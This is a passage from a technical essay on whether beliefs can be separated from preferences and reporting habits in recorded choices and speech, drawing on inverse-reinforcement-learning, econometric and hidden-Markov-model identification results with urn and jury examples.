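| | Starting belief | c | Threshold | × 2 | × 4 | × 8 |
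|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 1 | 80% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Ben | 27% | 1 | 60% | 43% | 60% | 75% |
| Cara | 50% | 0.29 | 60% | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| Verdict of all three | | | | acquit | convict | convict |

All three convict exactly when the evidence multiplies the odds by four or more. If their votes were partly random, Ann and Ben would still match, and Cara would match them if her k were 3.4 times as high. Similarly, when members of a central bank's committee vote for different interest rates, it can be unclear whether they disagree about the economy or about how much inflation matters.

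In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not break such ties. They model a person as a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy (an action for every situation). The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes, including false beliefs. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always some planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

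Nobody would believe in such a planner, so the interesting question is whether a preference for simplicity would exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. Together these determine the policy, so a description of them can't be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. But a few extra instructions will turn the policy into any of these explanations:

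- The person wants nothing and acts by rote.
- In every situation, the person wants to do exactly what they do.
- In every situation, the person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the action they like least.

These explanations are about as short as explanations can get. A believable one, with separate goals and particular biases, contains information that the policy doesn't need, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will usually be longer. Reversing the signs of both the rewards and the planner also gives an explanation about as short as the true one, but with every preference backwards. The urn speaker with c = −1 and k = −1 is a small example, since its description is only two minus signs longer than the ordinary speaker's.

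Part of the argument is informal because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the true explanation, so Armstrong and Mindermann consider only "reasonable" languages, which they cannot define exactly. They also assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so watching the person in more situations would not help. They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they err, and that these cannot be inferred from behaviour. A training process that favours simple models is therefore not guaranteed to find the beliefs people actually held.

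### Beliefs from repeated choices

Economists have been willing to make assumptions of this kind, and some of them are enough to separate beliefs from preferences. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, study people who face the same decision every year, such as whether a married woman takes a paid job. The household cares about its future income and has beliefs about how her working would affect it. These beliefs may be wrong, and the researcher doesn't observe them. In simplified form,

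log-odds of working in year t = taste for working + β × (effect of working on income, as the household sees it) × (value of future income in year t)

where β is the weight the household puts on next year relative to this one. The taste and the beliefs stay the same from year to year, while the value of the future changes as retirement approaches. Subtracting one year's equation from the next removes the taste. A further equation connects the value of the future in one year to its value in the next, and the researcher can then solve for the beliefs. With the beliefs in hand, the tastes follow.

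The method works for a juror's problem only if several demanding assumptions hold. The researcher must know β and the distribution of the random influences on choice, and must already know the household's beliefs in at least one case, for example because they are accurate at one income level. The researcher also sets the value of one option, such as staying at home, to zero. Choices must vary enough over time, and with three income levels the main version of the method needs six years of data. The researchers also extend the method to a finite number of types of people, a complication which a later section covers.

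An and colleagues applied it to American survey data on women between 39 and 60, with household income sorted into low, medium and high. Low-income households were too optimistic about moving up, and high-income households were too worried about moving down. The model predicts that with accurate beliefs, women in low- and medium-income households would work more and those in high-income households would work less. The researchers also simulated people with mistaken beliefs and then analysed the data as if those beliefs were accurate. The estimated tastes were off by 22% to 40%, and larger samples did not shrink the error.

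The method also requires that the household's beliefs about how income moves stay the same over time, which rules out learning. This matters a great deal for deliberation, because the method can recover a mistaken belief that people hold throughout, but not how they would revise it.

### Beliefs from costly attention

A result from November 2026 does let people learn before they choose. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, analyse people who are unsure what their options are worth and can pay to find out more, in money or effort. The cost is proportional to how much uncertainty the information removes on average. Someone who buys the best amount of information will choose option j with a probability proportional to

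P⁰(j) × e^(v(j)/λ)

Here v(j) is the true payoff of option j, and λ is the payoff the person gives up for each unit of information. P⁰(j) is the person's chance of choosing j, averaged over the payoffs they consider possible and weighted by their prior. A mistaken prior therefore affects the choice only through P⁰.

The researcher recovers payoffs first. Part of each payoff is uncertain to the person but depends on features that the researcher can observe. As these features vary from case to case, the real payoff changes while the prior stays the same, so changes in people's choices reveal how the features affect the payoff. This works even if the prior is wrong and the researcher doesn't know what it is. But choices depend only on payoffs divided by λ, so doubling every payoff along with λ leaves all choices the same, much as doubling k and halving c does at the urn. Kristensen and Zhu fix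 the scale by choosing a unit for payoffs, and can then recover λ as well.

The part of the payoff that the person already knows, such as a price, is harder to recover. Someone may favour an option because they like what they know about it or because they are hopeful about the rest. To separate these two reasons, the researcher must assume a good deal in advance about how the known part depends on its observed features. The researcher can then calculate P⁰ from the choices. How P⁰ changes with the known payoff determines the whole prior, including any mistakes in it.

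That last step works only if people do not differ in unrecorded ways. When they do, the researcher can still recover the uncertain part of the payoff, but Kristensen and Zhu found no general way to recover the known part. Their positive result for that case needs a prior fairly close to the truth, so it is least useful where people are badly mistaken. They also assume that the researcher knows which features belong to each part of the payoff, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

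This method would be difficult to apply to a jury. The theorem for uncertain payoffs requires at least three options, and a juror has only two, "guilty" and "not guilty". The researcher must also observe what determines the real payoffs, which for a juror would mean knowing something about whether the defendant committed the crime. In an urn experiment, the researcher knows which urn is on the table, but a jury transcript rarely settles whether the defendant is guilty.

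The people in this model update their beliefs by Bayes' rule once they have their information. The model can't represent a juror like Cara, who hears the same testimony as Ann but shifts her belief less than a third as far. Both economic methods recover beliefs by assuming in advance how beliefs change. In one method they stay fixed, and in the other they follow Bayes' rule.

### What new evidence would reveal

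Drawing more balls from the same urns would never separate c from k. After six net red draws, all four speakers in the first table say "I lean A" 99.4% of the time, while their beliefs range from 62% to almost 100%. Even if an imitator correctly predicted all their words on evidence it had never seen, c could still be any positive number.

An analyst can learn more by comparing a speaker's responses to evidence of different strengths. Suppose a speaker with k = 2 has c = 0.5 for the 70/30 urns and c = 1 for the 60/40 urns. The product ck is then 1 for the 70/30 urns and 2 for the 60/40 urns. If the speaker uses the same reporting rule for both, the analyst can tell that the speaker is twice as responsive to the weaker evidence, but not how responsive they are to either. So the words alone could show, at least in relative terms, the pattern from the card-deck experiments, in which people overreacted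 to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones.

Further testimony would not distinguish Ann, Ben and Cara, because it adds to what they already believe, so they would keep reaching the same verdicts. News that replaces their beliefs would lead them to different verdicts. Suppose they learn that the defendant was picked at random from ten suspects, exactly seven of whom are guilty, and that everything they have heard so far applies equally to all ten. If they accept this, all three now put the probability of guilt at 70%. Ann acquits, while Ben and Cara convict. Then a witness gives an alibi that should halve the odds of guilt. Ben drops to 54% and acquits, but Cara only drops to 66% and still convicts.

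Giving the households accurate information would also distinguish beliefs from tastes. Seeing the real figures should change a woman's decision to stay at home if she made it because she underestimated how much working would add to her family's income, but not if she simply prefers to be at home.

No evidence would ever make the sign-reversed people in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument act differently from the ordinary person. Both follow the same policy, which covers every situation, including any news they might receive.

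## When a long enough record determines the updating rule

Some differences in how people update do show up in their words if the record follows each person for long enough. Suppose an interviewer repeatedly asks two people which of two urns, A or B, they favour, without drawing any balls. Each person always leans towards one urn but sometimes switches for unrecorded reasons. The steady speaker rarely switches but reports the lean carelessly, while the fickle speaker switches often but reports it carefully.

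| | Steady speaker | Fickle speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same lean until the next turn | 90% | 72.5% |
| Names the urn they lean towards | 80% | 90% |
| Says "A" after saying "A" | 64% | 64% |
| Says "A" after saying "A", then "B" | 46% | 39% |

An observer can tell these people apart by how they answer over three turns, but not by how often one answer follows another. When the steady speaker says "A" and then "B", the "B" is quite likely to be a slip, so they return to "A" more often.

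Three turns are enough to recover the exact probabilities. Both speakers repeat themselves from one turn to the next 14.4 percentage points more often than chance. Over a gap of two turns, the excess is 11.5 points for the steady speaker and 6.5 for the fickle one. The ratio of the second excess to the first, 0.8 for the steady speaker and 0.45 for the fickle one, equals twice the probability of keeping a lean, minus one. That probability is part of the updating rule, while the probability of naming the lean is part of the reporting rule, so here the words alone are enough to separate the two rules.

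### Four turns or five

Hu and Shum (2012) prove a much more general theorem. In their model, each period has an observed part and a hidden part. In a transcript, the observed part would be a person's latest words and any recorded evidence, and the hidden part would be the person's belief state. One of Hu and Shum's examples is a shopper who learns about brands. The data include which brand the shopper buys and how many advertisements they have seen, but not what they currently think of each brand.

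The law of motion is the probability of this period's words, evidence and belief, given last period's. It contains both the updating rule and the reporting rule. Under the theorem's conditions, four consecutive periods of data are enough to identify the law of motion if it stays the same over time, and five are enough if it changes. The analyst doesn't have to assume that any of the probabilities follow a particular curve, such as the logistic curve in the urn example.

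Four periods means four turns from each of a great many people, because the analyst needs to know how often every sequence of turns occurs. One long record can sometimes replace these many short ones. In *Learning Markov Processes with Latent Variables*, Higgins and Jochmans (2025) prove a four-observation result that applies to both, provided the long record's behaviour is stable over time.

The proof treats the past, present and future as separate views of the same hidden belief. Suppose belief has a few possible levels, and fix what the person says now (w) and what they said in the turn before (w′). The analyst can then fill in a table M(w, w′) from the data. It has a column for everything the person might have said two turns ago and a row for everything they might say next. Each entry is the chance of saying w now and the row's words next, given w′ and the column's words. The table factors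 as

M(w, w′) = F(w) × D(w, w′) × P(w′)

F(w) gives the chances of the next turn's words at each level of belief. D(w, w′) is a diagonal matrix with the chance of saying w after w′ at each level. P(w′) gives the chance of each level, given the past.

None of the factors is observable, but F doesn't depend on w′ and P doesn't depend on w. The analyst therefore picks a second present utterance v and a second previous utterance v′, which gives four tables. Multiplying M(w, w′) by the inverse of M(v, w′) cancels P(w′), and the same step with v′ cancels P(v′). Combining the two results also cancels F(v), which leaves

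a matrix computed from the data = F(w) × Δ × F(w)⁻¹

where Δ is diagonal. This is an eigenvalue decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, and it returns both F(w) and Δ. (A later section works through a similar calculation with numbers.)

Once the analyst knows F(w), they can remove it from the original table to find how present words and present belief jointly depend on the past. Linking this turn's belief to the last turn's also requires F for the last turn. If the law of motion is stable, F is the same for both turns. If the law changes, the analyst has to repeat the calculation one turn earlier, which is why that case requires five turns. For a belief that can take any value, integral operators replace the matrices, and the argument is otherwise the same.

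### Memory

The Markov condition requires that last period's words, evidence and belief contain everything from the past that matters for this period. Long-range dependence among the words is not evidence against the condition, because it concerns the words and the belief together. Shai and colleagues note that token sequences from a hidden-state process are generally not Markov themselves, and that predicting the next token well may require context from arbitrarily far back.

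But a person's current belief about the urn sometimes omits past information that affects the next update. Suppose two people both give urn A a 70% chance. One has seen a single red ball, and the other has seen a white ball and then two red ones. Both now learn that an assistant planted the first ball, so its color is not evidence. If they are Bayesians, the first person drops to 50% and the second rises to 84%. If that first ball came more than one turn ago, the Markov condition fails, because identical beliefs and identical news lead to different new beliefs. This happens often in real deliberation, for instance when a jury learns that a witness lied.

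When the next belief depends on a limited number of earlier ones, analysts can often include those earlier beliefs in the hidden state, as *Estimation and Inference for Latent Markov Models by Fourier Recursions* (2026) describes. With ten levels of belief, a state that includes the last two beliefs has 100 possible values and one that includes the last three has 1,000, and analysts must be able to tell them all apart from the words. For a juror who rethinks the opening statement on the last day of a trial, the state would have to cover hundreds of turns.

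### Speakers who hear themselves

Someone who has just said "I lean A" may say it again to seem consistent, or may talk themselves into believing it. Hu and Shum allow both effects, since last turn's words may influence both this turn's words and this turn's belief. Their "limited feedback" condition rules out a direct effect of last turn's belief on this turn's words, so the earlier belief can affect them only through the current belief and through what the person said last turn.

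People deliberating often say things that break this condition, such as "I was surer of that before lunch" or "you've changed my mind", which depend on both the old belief and the new one. Treating the two beliefs together as the hidden state doesn't solve the problem, because the proof then fails at another point. It would need the next turn's words to distinguish people who hold the same belief now but held different ones earlier. Once the current belief and words are given, the earlier belief has no further effect on the next turn, so those people sound the same from then on. Hu and Shum suggest other ways to relax the condition, either by restricting how choices depend on the hidden state or by using models with a longer memory, which they were still working on.

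Feedback from words to words turns out to be necessary for their proof. The decomposition has a unique answer only if the entries of Δ, its eigenvalues, are finite and can be told apart. For a person at belief level x, the entry is

Δ(x) = [chance of w after w′ / chance of v after w′] ÷ [chance of w after v′ / chance of v after v′]

This odds ratio measures how strongly the last utterance affects the present one, so the effect of a person's earlier words has to vary with what they believe. Hu and Shum's simulated agents, which had two hidden states and two possible actions, met this condition easily. In one state they repeated their last action 95% of the time (an odds ratio of 361), and in the other they nearly ignored it (an odds ratio of 1.5).

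Speakers would fit this pattern if they fell back on repetition when wavering but not when convinced. They would not fit it under the simplest model of verbal habit, in which having said "I lean A" adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of saying it again. The odds ratio is then the same at every belief, and with only two phrases to compare, the proof fails. It also fails for the steady and fickle speakers, whose earlier words have no effect, so every ratio is 1. Three turns were still enough to identify their rules, so the rule may still be identifiable when this condition fails, but the analyst needs a different proof.

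### Fatigue, topics and company

People tire over a long session, and conversations drift. The five-period theorem allows the law of motion to change between periods, so it can handle a general decline in attention after the second hour. But it assumes that everyone follows the same law in the same period. If one jury starts discussing the alibi on its tenth turn and another on its fiftieth, averaging their tenth turns mixes two different laws. An analyst who records the current topic can treat it as part of the observed state, which helps if the topic is easy to name. Lasting differences between people cause a similar problem, which the next section covers.

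Groups are harder to analyze. Hu and Shum model the hidden state as a single number and leave the case of several hidden states to later work. Twelve jurors with only three levels of belief each have 531,441 possible combinations. The analyst could follow one juror at a time and treat everyone else's remarks as recorded evidence, but this would still miss how the juror interprets a frown across the table.

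### Whether words are rich enough

Here invertibility requires that no level of belief produce the same distribution of words in the next turn as a mixture of other levels. The past must also be informative, meaning that different things said earlier lead to sufficiently different beliefs now.

Hu and Shum show how easily this can fail with two versions of the bus depot model. In both, the data contain each bus's mileage since its last engine replacement and whether the manager replaces the engine. In the version that fails, the hidden state affects only how much the manager wants to keep the old engine, so once he replaces it, the next mileage reading has the same distribution whatever the hidden state was. In the version that works, the hidden state affects how fast the bus adds miles, so the finely graded mileage readings continue to reflect it. A juror's belief that showed only in yes-or-no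 votes would resemble the version that fails.

More generally, according to the same paper, a model may be underidentified without further assumptions if its hidden state is continuous and everything observable is discrete. Recorded deliberation fits this case, since beliefs are continuous and words are discrete.

Long passages might seem to get around this because there are 10⁶⁰ possible strings of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, far more than the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100. Longer answers do help in the simplest case, where each person's answers depend only on their belief. One answer per person could not separate the room where everyone is at 50% from the room split between 84% and 16%. If each person gives two answers, the two agree half the time in the first room and nearly three-quarters of the time in the second.

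If people say "I lean A" with a probability equal to their belief, n independent answers determine the averages of belief, belief squared, and so on up to the nth power. Each further answer narrows the possible distributions of belief. A finite number of answers is enough to determine the distribution completely if belief can take only a fixed set of levels, but not if the distribution is continuous.

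The sentences of a passage aren't independent answers. Someone who opens with "I lean A" will probably spend the next five sentences defending A, and those sentences depend on the opening as much as on the belief. If a speaker always repeated their first answer, a thousand repetitions would reveal no more than the first did. Much of a passage also isn't about the speaker's confidence. Passages therefore probably contain enough information to distinguish a few belief levels, such as "doubtful", "torn" and "nearly sure", but there is little reason to expect them to distinguish 61% from 62%.

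Even when every condition holds, estimates can be imprecise if one of the conditions nearly fails. Hu and Shum's simulation used 50,000 agents, and its two hidden states behaved very differently. One probability of about 5% still had a standard error of 7.5 percentage points when the estimate used only the observed actions. When the hidden states were visible too, the standard error was 0.2 points, about 40 times smaller. For several other probabilities, hiding the state made the standard error 11 to 18 times larger. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up for a factor of 40 takes about 1,600 times as many agents.

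*Learning Overcomplete HMMs* (2017) proves that no polynomial number of samples is enough to learn some models with many hidden states and few words, in which each state leads at random to many others. It also gives favourable results for when each state leads to only a few others and the process rarely returns to a state within a few steps. Beliefs may well meet the first condition by moving in small steps, but they also tend to stay where they are, which seems to violate the second.

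### Levels of belief without their values

If a set of transcripts passes every test so far, the decomposition gives the analyst a list of hidden states, the words that go with each, and the chances of moving between them. It does not attach a probability to any of the states. It doesn't even order them, because an eigenvalue decomposition is equally correct with its columns shuffled.

To normalise the hidden state, Hu and Shum assume that some known summary of the next observation, such as its mean or median, always rises with the state, and they use that summary as the state's value. This loses nothing for their purposes, because they treat an unobserved state and any order-preserving relabelling of it as equivalent. In *Learning Markov Processes with Latent Variables*, too, the hidden states can be recovered only up to an arbitrary relabelling.

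The analyst can learn that a red ball moves a person from saying "I lean A" 70% of the time to saying it 84% of the time, but the theorem doesn't separate c from k, so much of the belief dynamics remains unknown. To turn the states into probabilities, the analyst would need a summary known to equal the belief. For example, the median stated probability would work if people in each state reported honestly and without bias on average.

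The theorem can still show how many turns a change of mind usually lasts, whether people move back as readily as they moved forward, and whether hearing themselves speak entrenches them. These properties of the updating rule don't depend on the numbers attached to the states.

### Three views and Kruskal's theorem

The steady and fickle speakers are hidden Markov models in which each utterance depends only on the current hidden state. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, prove that the joint distribution of three consecutive observations identifies such a model, up to the labels of its states. The proof requires that the analyst know the number of states, K. It also requires that the states' word distributions be linearly independent, and likewise the rows of the transition probability table, meaning that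 none is a weighted combination of the others.

The three views appear here in their purest form. Given the state x in the middle turn, the three utterances are independent of each other, so

P(w₁, w₂, w₃) = Σ P(x) × P(w₁ given x) × P(w₂ given x) × P(w₃ given x)

with the sum running over the K states. The left-hand side is a three-way array, a block of numbers with one cell for each combination of three utterances. Each hidden state contributes a simple block, formed by multiplying three lists together.

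Two utterances would give an ordinary table, and a table usually splits into such products in many ways, much as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. A three-way array often splits in only one way. A theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977 gives a condition that guarantees this. For each view, collect the K lists of word probabilities, one per state. Their Kruskal rank is the largest number r such that every choice of r lists is linearly independent. The split is unique, apart from the order and scaling of its parts, if

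Kruskal rank of view 1 + Kruskal rank of view 2 + Kruskal rank of view 3 ≥ 2K + 2

If the lists in each view are independent, the left side is 3K, and the condition holds whenever K is at least 2. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) uses this count to identify a model whose observations are whole curves instead of words.

With three belief levels and only two phrases, no view can have a Kruskal rank above 2, because three lists of two numbers cannot be linearly independent. The ranks therefore sum to at most 6, but the condition requires 8. A third phrase could raise the sum to 9. A longer record could also raise it, up to a point. With five turns, the analyst can treat the first two together as the past and the last two as the future. Each pair of turns has four possible combinations of phrases, so its rank can reach 3. The middle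 turn's rank can still reach only 2, so the sum can reach 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, which just meets the condition.

*Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models* (2014) extends this trade-off. With 2K + 1 observations for K belief levels, or seven turns for three levels, the word distributions only need to differ from one another, as long as the transition probabilities are well behaved. A longer record can therefore replace a richer vocabulary when the number of belief levels is finite.

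States that share a word distribution are a harder case. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) calls them aliased and gives the example of a robot whose sensors give the same readings in two different places. A juror may say "I'm not sure" because the evidence is thin or because strong evidence points both ways. Only what comes later in the record can distinguish these states, because the next witness may move a juror with thin evidence much further.

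Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet explain in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters* that identifying the parameters becomes impossible in general as the states become alike, or as the table of transitions approaches the point where its rows stop being independent. A group whose members' beliefs changed at random each turn would be at this limit, because its transcript would be a string of unrelated utterances. The hidden states can be recovered only if beliefs persist to some degree between turns.

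A hidden Markov model also leaves out the effect of earlier words on later ones, which can badly mislead an analyst working with text. For example, one speaker might stay permanently at 50% and repeat their last answer 64% of the time. Another might always name the urn they favour, with a lean that survives to the next turn 64% of the time. Their transcripts would have the same distribution at every length, so an analyst who applied the hidden Markov theorem would wrongly conclude that the first speaker keeps changing their mind. Hu and Shum's theorem covers neither speaker, because the first has no hidden state that varies and the second has states in which some words never occur.

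*Independent Innovation Analysis for Nonlinear Vector Autoregressive Process* (2020) covers models in which each observation depends on both the hidden state and the previous observation. It proves that, under certain conditions, a record of 2K − 1 consecutive observations is long enough when there are K states. But the analyst still needs good reason to think that there are K different states behind the words, and the transcript of the person stuck at 50% would not provide one.

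### Predicting one token or two

Machine-learning researchers have asked the same question about training tasks. In *Masked prediction tasks*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022) study models that learn by filling in masked tokens. They assume that a hidden Markov model produced the text and that the trained predictor is perfect, and ask whether its predictions determine how the hidden states move and which tokens each state produces. The hidden Markov models they consider have at least as many tokens as hidden states, and each state is equally common in the long run.

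Predicting one token from its neighbour is not enough to determine the updating rule. The steady and fickle speakers both say "A" after "A" 64% of the time, so a perfect predictor for one is also perfect for the other. A different measure of prediction error would not help because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the predictor outputs only a list of token probabilities, and both models produce the same list.

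Adding more one-token tasks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Predicting the third answer from the first would separate our two speakers, because the two answers match 62% of the time for the steady speaker and 56% for the fickle one. But Liu and colleagues construct a pair of three-state models that agree on this task as well, and on both tasks in reverse. They start from one model and slightly rotate its table of token probabilities, keeping every row and column total unchanged, then rotate the transition table to match. Each one-token prediction multiplies these tables together, which cancels the rotations.

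Predicting any two of three consecutive tokens jointly from the third identifies the model. For each possible value of the given token, the predictor gives a table of probabilities for the other two. Stacking these tables produces a three-way array, and Kruskal's theorem applies because each of the array's three views has rank K. A rotation that cancels in a two-way table does not cancel in this array.

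The kind of signal matters as well as the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that when each hidden state produces a continuous measurement with a bell-shaped distribution, and the centres of these distributions all lie at the same known distance from zero, predicting one measurement from its neighbour is enough to determine the updating rule. The centres can be worked out from how the predictor's output changes as the measurement varies smoothly. Tokens from a short discrete list don't vary smoothly, so they don't provide this information.

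An ordinary language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, so the limits of one-token tasks don't apply to it. Multiplying its probability for the second token given the first by its probability for the third given both yields the joint prediction that identifies the hidden Markov model. A perfect imitator likewise matches the distribution of whole transcripts, so its output determines whatever that distribution determines, under the same assumptions and up to the same relabelling.

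### From the distribution to the network

In principle, an analyst could take the probability of each three-turn sequence from the imitator, instead of counting how often the sequence occurs in the transcripts, and decompose those probabilities. But real imitators are imperfect, and the decomposition can magnify their errors. After "A" and then "B", only seven points separate the steady speaker from the fickle one, so an analyst using a model that was off by that much would identify the wrong speaker.

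In this procedure, the analyst finds the updating rule. The theorems show that the rule can be computed from the distribution, but not that a trained network computes, stores or uses it. A network could match the steady speaker's transcripts with a large table listing the chance of "A" after every recorded history. Nothing in the table would correspond to a 90% chance of keeping a lean or a 20% chance of a slip, although an analyst could work out both from its entries.

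The belief-geometry experiments showed that trained transformers contain something more compact than a table. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves that a finite summary of the past can be enough for the best possible token predictions, but that linear methods recover this summary only up to an invertible linear change. The internal state can also change in some directions without affecting the output. So even a compact summary need not keep the updating rule separate from the reporting rule.

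Whether the network separates the updating rule from the reporting rule will matter when only one of them changes. Suppose someone starts paying both speakers to name their true lean, and each then does so 95% of the time. The steady speaker will give the same answer on consecutive turns 82% of the time and the fickle one 68%. An analyst who has extracted both rules from the old transcripts can calculate these figures in advance by changing the reporting rule and keeping the updating rule. A network that matched the old transcripts perfectly may have no way to make that change, and it could go on predicting 64% for both speakers.

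## Telling a changed mind from a mixture of people

The theorems in the last section assume that everyone follows the same rules. Real collections of transcripts pool people who differ, and lasting differences between them can look like a stance that persists within each person.

Consider two groups of speakers. In the mixed group, half the people say "A" with probability 0.9 each time someone asks, and the other half say it with probability 0.1. Nobody in this group changes their mind, and their earlier answers don't affect later ones. In the uniform group, each person starts with "A" or "B" at even odds, always says what they think, and keeps the same stance from one statement to the next with probability 0.82.

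| Statements | Mixed group | Uniform group |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| A, B | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B, A | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B, B | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| A, A, A | 0.365 | 0.336 |
| A, A, B | 0.045 | 0.074 |
| A, B, A | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| A, B, B | 0.045 | 0.074 |

(Swapping "A" and "B" gives the other four three-statement rows.)

With two statements per person, both groups produce the same table of answers. In the mixed group, the chance of "A" twice is half of 0.9² plus half of 0.1², or 0.41. In the uniform group, it is half of 0.82, which is also 0.41. Even with a million such pairs, an analyst could not tell whether 18% of people change their minds between statements or nobody does.

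The groups differ in their third statements, most clearly among people who said "A" and then "B". In the mixed group, these people are equally likely to be of either type, so half go back to "A". In the uniform group, they have really changed their minds, and only 18% go back.

A quick test can also check for a single population in which each statement depends only on the one before it. The test sorts everyone whose second statement was "A" into four cells by their first and third statements. In the uniform group, the first statement doesn't help predict the third once the second is known, so the product of the two cells where the first and third match equals the product of the two where they differ (0.336 × 0.016 = 0.074 × 0.074, up to rounding). In the mixed group, the first product (0.365 × 0.045) is about eight times the second (0.045 × 0.045).

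Sociologists have a similar dispute about whether people keep updating their attitudes as they meet new information, or settle them early in life and then give survey answers that vary around a fixed disposition. If attitudes are settled, answers from the first and third interviews should match as often as answers from the first and second. The first and third statements match 82% of the time in our mixed group and 70% in our uniform one. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* compared the two views on 183 items from the General Social Survey, an American survey that interviewed some people repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. The results were complex but fit the settled view somewhat better.

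That finding depends partly on how long researchers follow people. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that the evidence for stability came from short panels, while studies using longer panels have found that attitudes change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes part of the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. Attitudes may also change quite differently over several years than beliefs do during an afternoon's argument.

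### How many statements it takes

The analyst could solve for both types of speaker in the example because three statements provide enough numbers. If each type's chance of saying "A" can differ from turn to turn, T turns involve 2T + 1 unknowns, which are the 2T chances and the share of people in the first type. The observed table has 2^T cells that must sum to one, so it supplies 2^T − 1 numbers. With two turns, the table supplies three numbers for five unknowns, but with three turns it supplies seven numbers for seven unknowns.

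Distinguishing more types of people takes more turns. If each person's chance of saying "A" never changes, the order of their statements carries no information, and each extra turn supplies only one new number. With M types there are M chances and M − 1 shares to find, so the analyst needs 2M − 1 turns. A third group, in which 32% of people always say "A", 32% always say "B" and 36% toss a coin for each statement, would have the same three-statement table as the mixed group. The fourth statement is the first to separate them, because four "A"s in a row occur 34.3% of the time in the third group and 32.8% in the mixed group. An analyst who stopped at three statements would have to assume the number of types.

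Recorded evidence reduces the number of turns needed to tell a changed mind from a mixture of people. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, study people who make repeated choices and some of whose circumstances, called covariates, are also observed. In the simple case, a person's past choices affect the present one only through these covariates, which evolve in the same way for every type of person. Three periods are then enough if the covariates take at least as many values as there are types and affect the types' choices differently enough. As Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006) explain in an earlier version, this is because each sequence of covariate values gives the analyst a separate table. With three possible values and three periods there are 27 sequences, but each value adds only a few unknowns per type.

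In the urn example, the covariate could be the net number of red draws, with a fresh urn each round so that old evidence doesn't carry over. The sluggish type (c = 0.5) and the excitable type (c = 1.5) from earlier both have k = 1. When the draws balance, both types say "I lean A" half the time, so balanced rounds can't distinguish them. After one net red draw, the sluggish type says "I lean A" 60% of the time and the excitable type 78%.

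Adding an ordinary type with c = 1 makes the problem harder. This type says "I lean A" 70% of the time after one net red draw and 84% after two. The other two types average 69% and 81%, so separating all three would take a great deal of data, even though the theorem applies.

### When past words affect present ones

If people's earlier statements influence their later ones, Kasahara and Shimotsu's method requires six turns. The analyst keeps only people who said the same thing, say "A", at turns one, three and five. Turns two and four then each lie between two "A"s, and turn six follows one. If each statement is influenced only by the one just before it, the statements at turns two, four and six are independent of each other among people of the same type, so the three-statement argument applies to them. The analyst then repeats the procedure for people who said "B" at turns one, three and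 five.

Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in this argument. Each repetition recovers the types in an arbitrary order, and nothing shows which type in one repetition matches which type in another. Suppose the first repetition shows that after "A", one type says "A" again 90% of the time and the other 60%. The second shows that after "B", one type says "A" 50% of the time and the other 30%. If the 90% and the 30% belong to the same type, that type is strongly influenced by what it last said (a difference of 60 points) and the other barely (10 points). If the 90% and the 50% belong to the same type, both types are moderately influenced, by 40 and 30 points.

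Hu and Shum's four-period method avoids this problem by assuming a known order for the hidden states. Higgins and Jochmans show that the analyst can match the types from the data without that assumption. People who go from "A" to "B" appear in the evidence about both statements, so their transitions show which type found after "A" matches which type found after "B". Four statements are then enough. The types still have no names, but the analyst can follow each one across all its behaviour.

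Their proof has three conditions. After any statement, no type's distribution of next statements may be a weighted combination of the others'. For each statement, the types must also differ in how likely they are to follow some route from it back to itself. Finally, there must be one statement that every type can connect to every other statement by some route. The first condition limits the number of types to the number of possible statements, so with two possible statements, four turns allow only two types. Six turns allow four types, and eight turns allow eight.

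All these results assume a limit on how much of the past can affect the next statement. If the last p statements affect it, Higgins and Jochmans need 3 + p statements. Without any limit, even an endless record would not distinguish our mixed group from some single population. In the mixed group, people who have said "A" once say it again 82% of the time, rising to 89% after two "A"s and 90% after three. A single population in which everyone became more entrenched at these rates, and matched the mixed group's averages after every other history, would produce the same transcripts, so the analyst has to decide whether such people are plausible.

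### What people knew and what they learned

Two people with the same record may also react differently to the same news because one of them knew something beforehand. Bunting and colleagues' model of workers has both kinds of hidden ability. In simplified form,

log wage = part predicted by the record + known ability + undiscovered ability + luck

Suppose two workers with the same record both earn 5% more than that record predicts. One privately expected to earn 8% more and is disappointed, while the other expected 2% more and is pleased. If undiscovered ability and luck vary equally, a Bayesian attributes half of any surprise to ability. The first worker then lowers their estimate of their undiscovered ability by 1.5 points, and the second raises theirs by 1.5. An analyst who ignored what the workers already knew would conclude that both had received good news.

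The problem is much easier when nobody has lasting private knowledge. Workers with the same history of wages and jobs then have the same information about their abilities, so any difference in their next job choice is unrelated to ability. The analyst can calculate how likely each history was to lead to each job and reweight the wages accordingly, which corrects for workers choosing their own jobs. This works for any shape of the ability and luck distributions, provided that some workers with each history choose each job.

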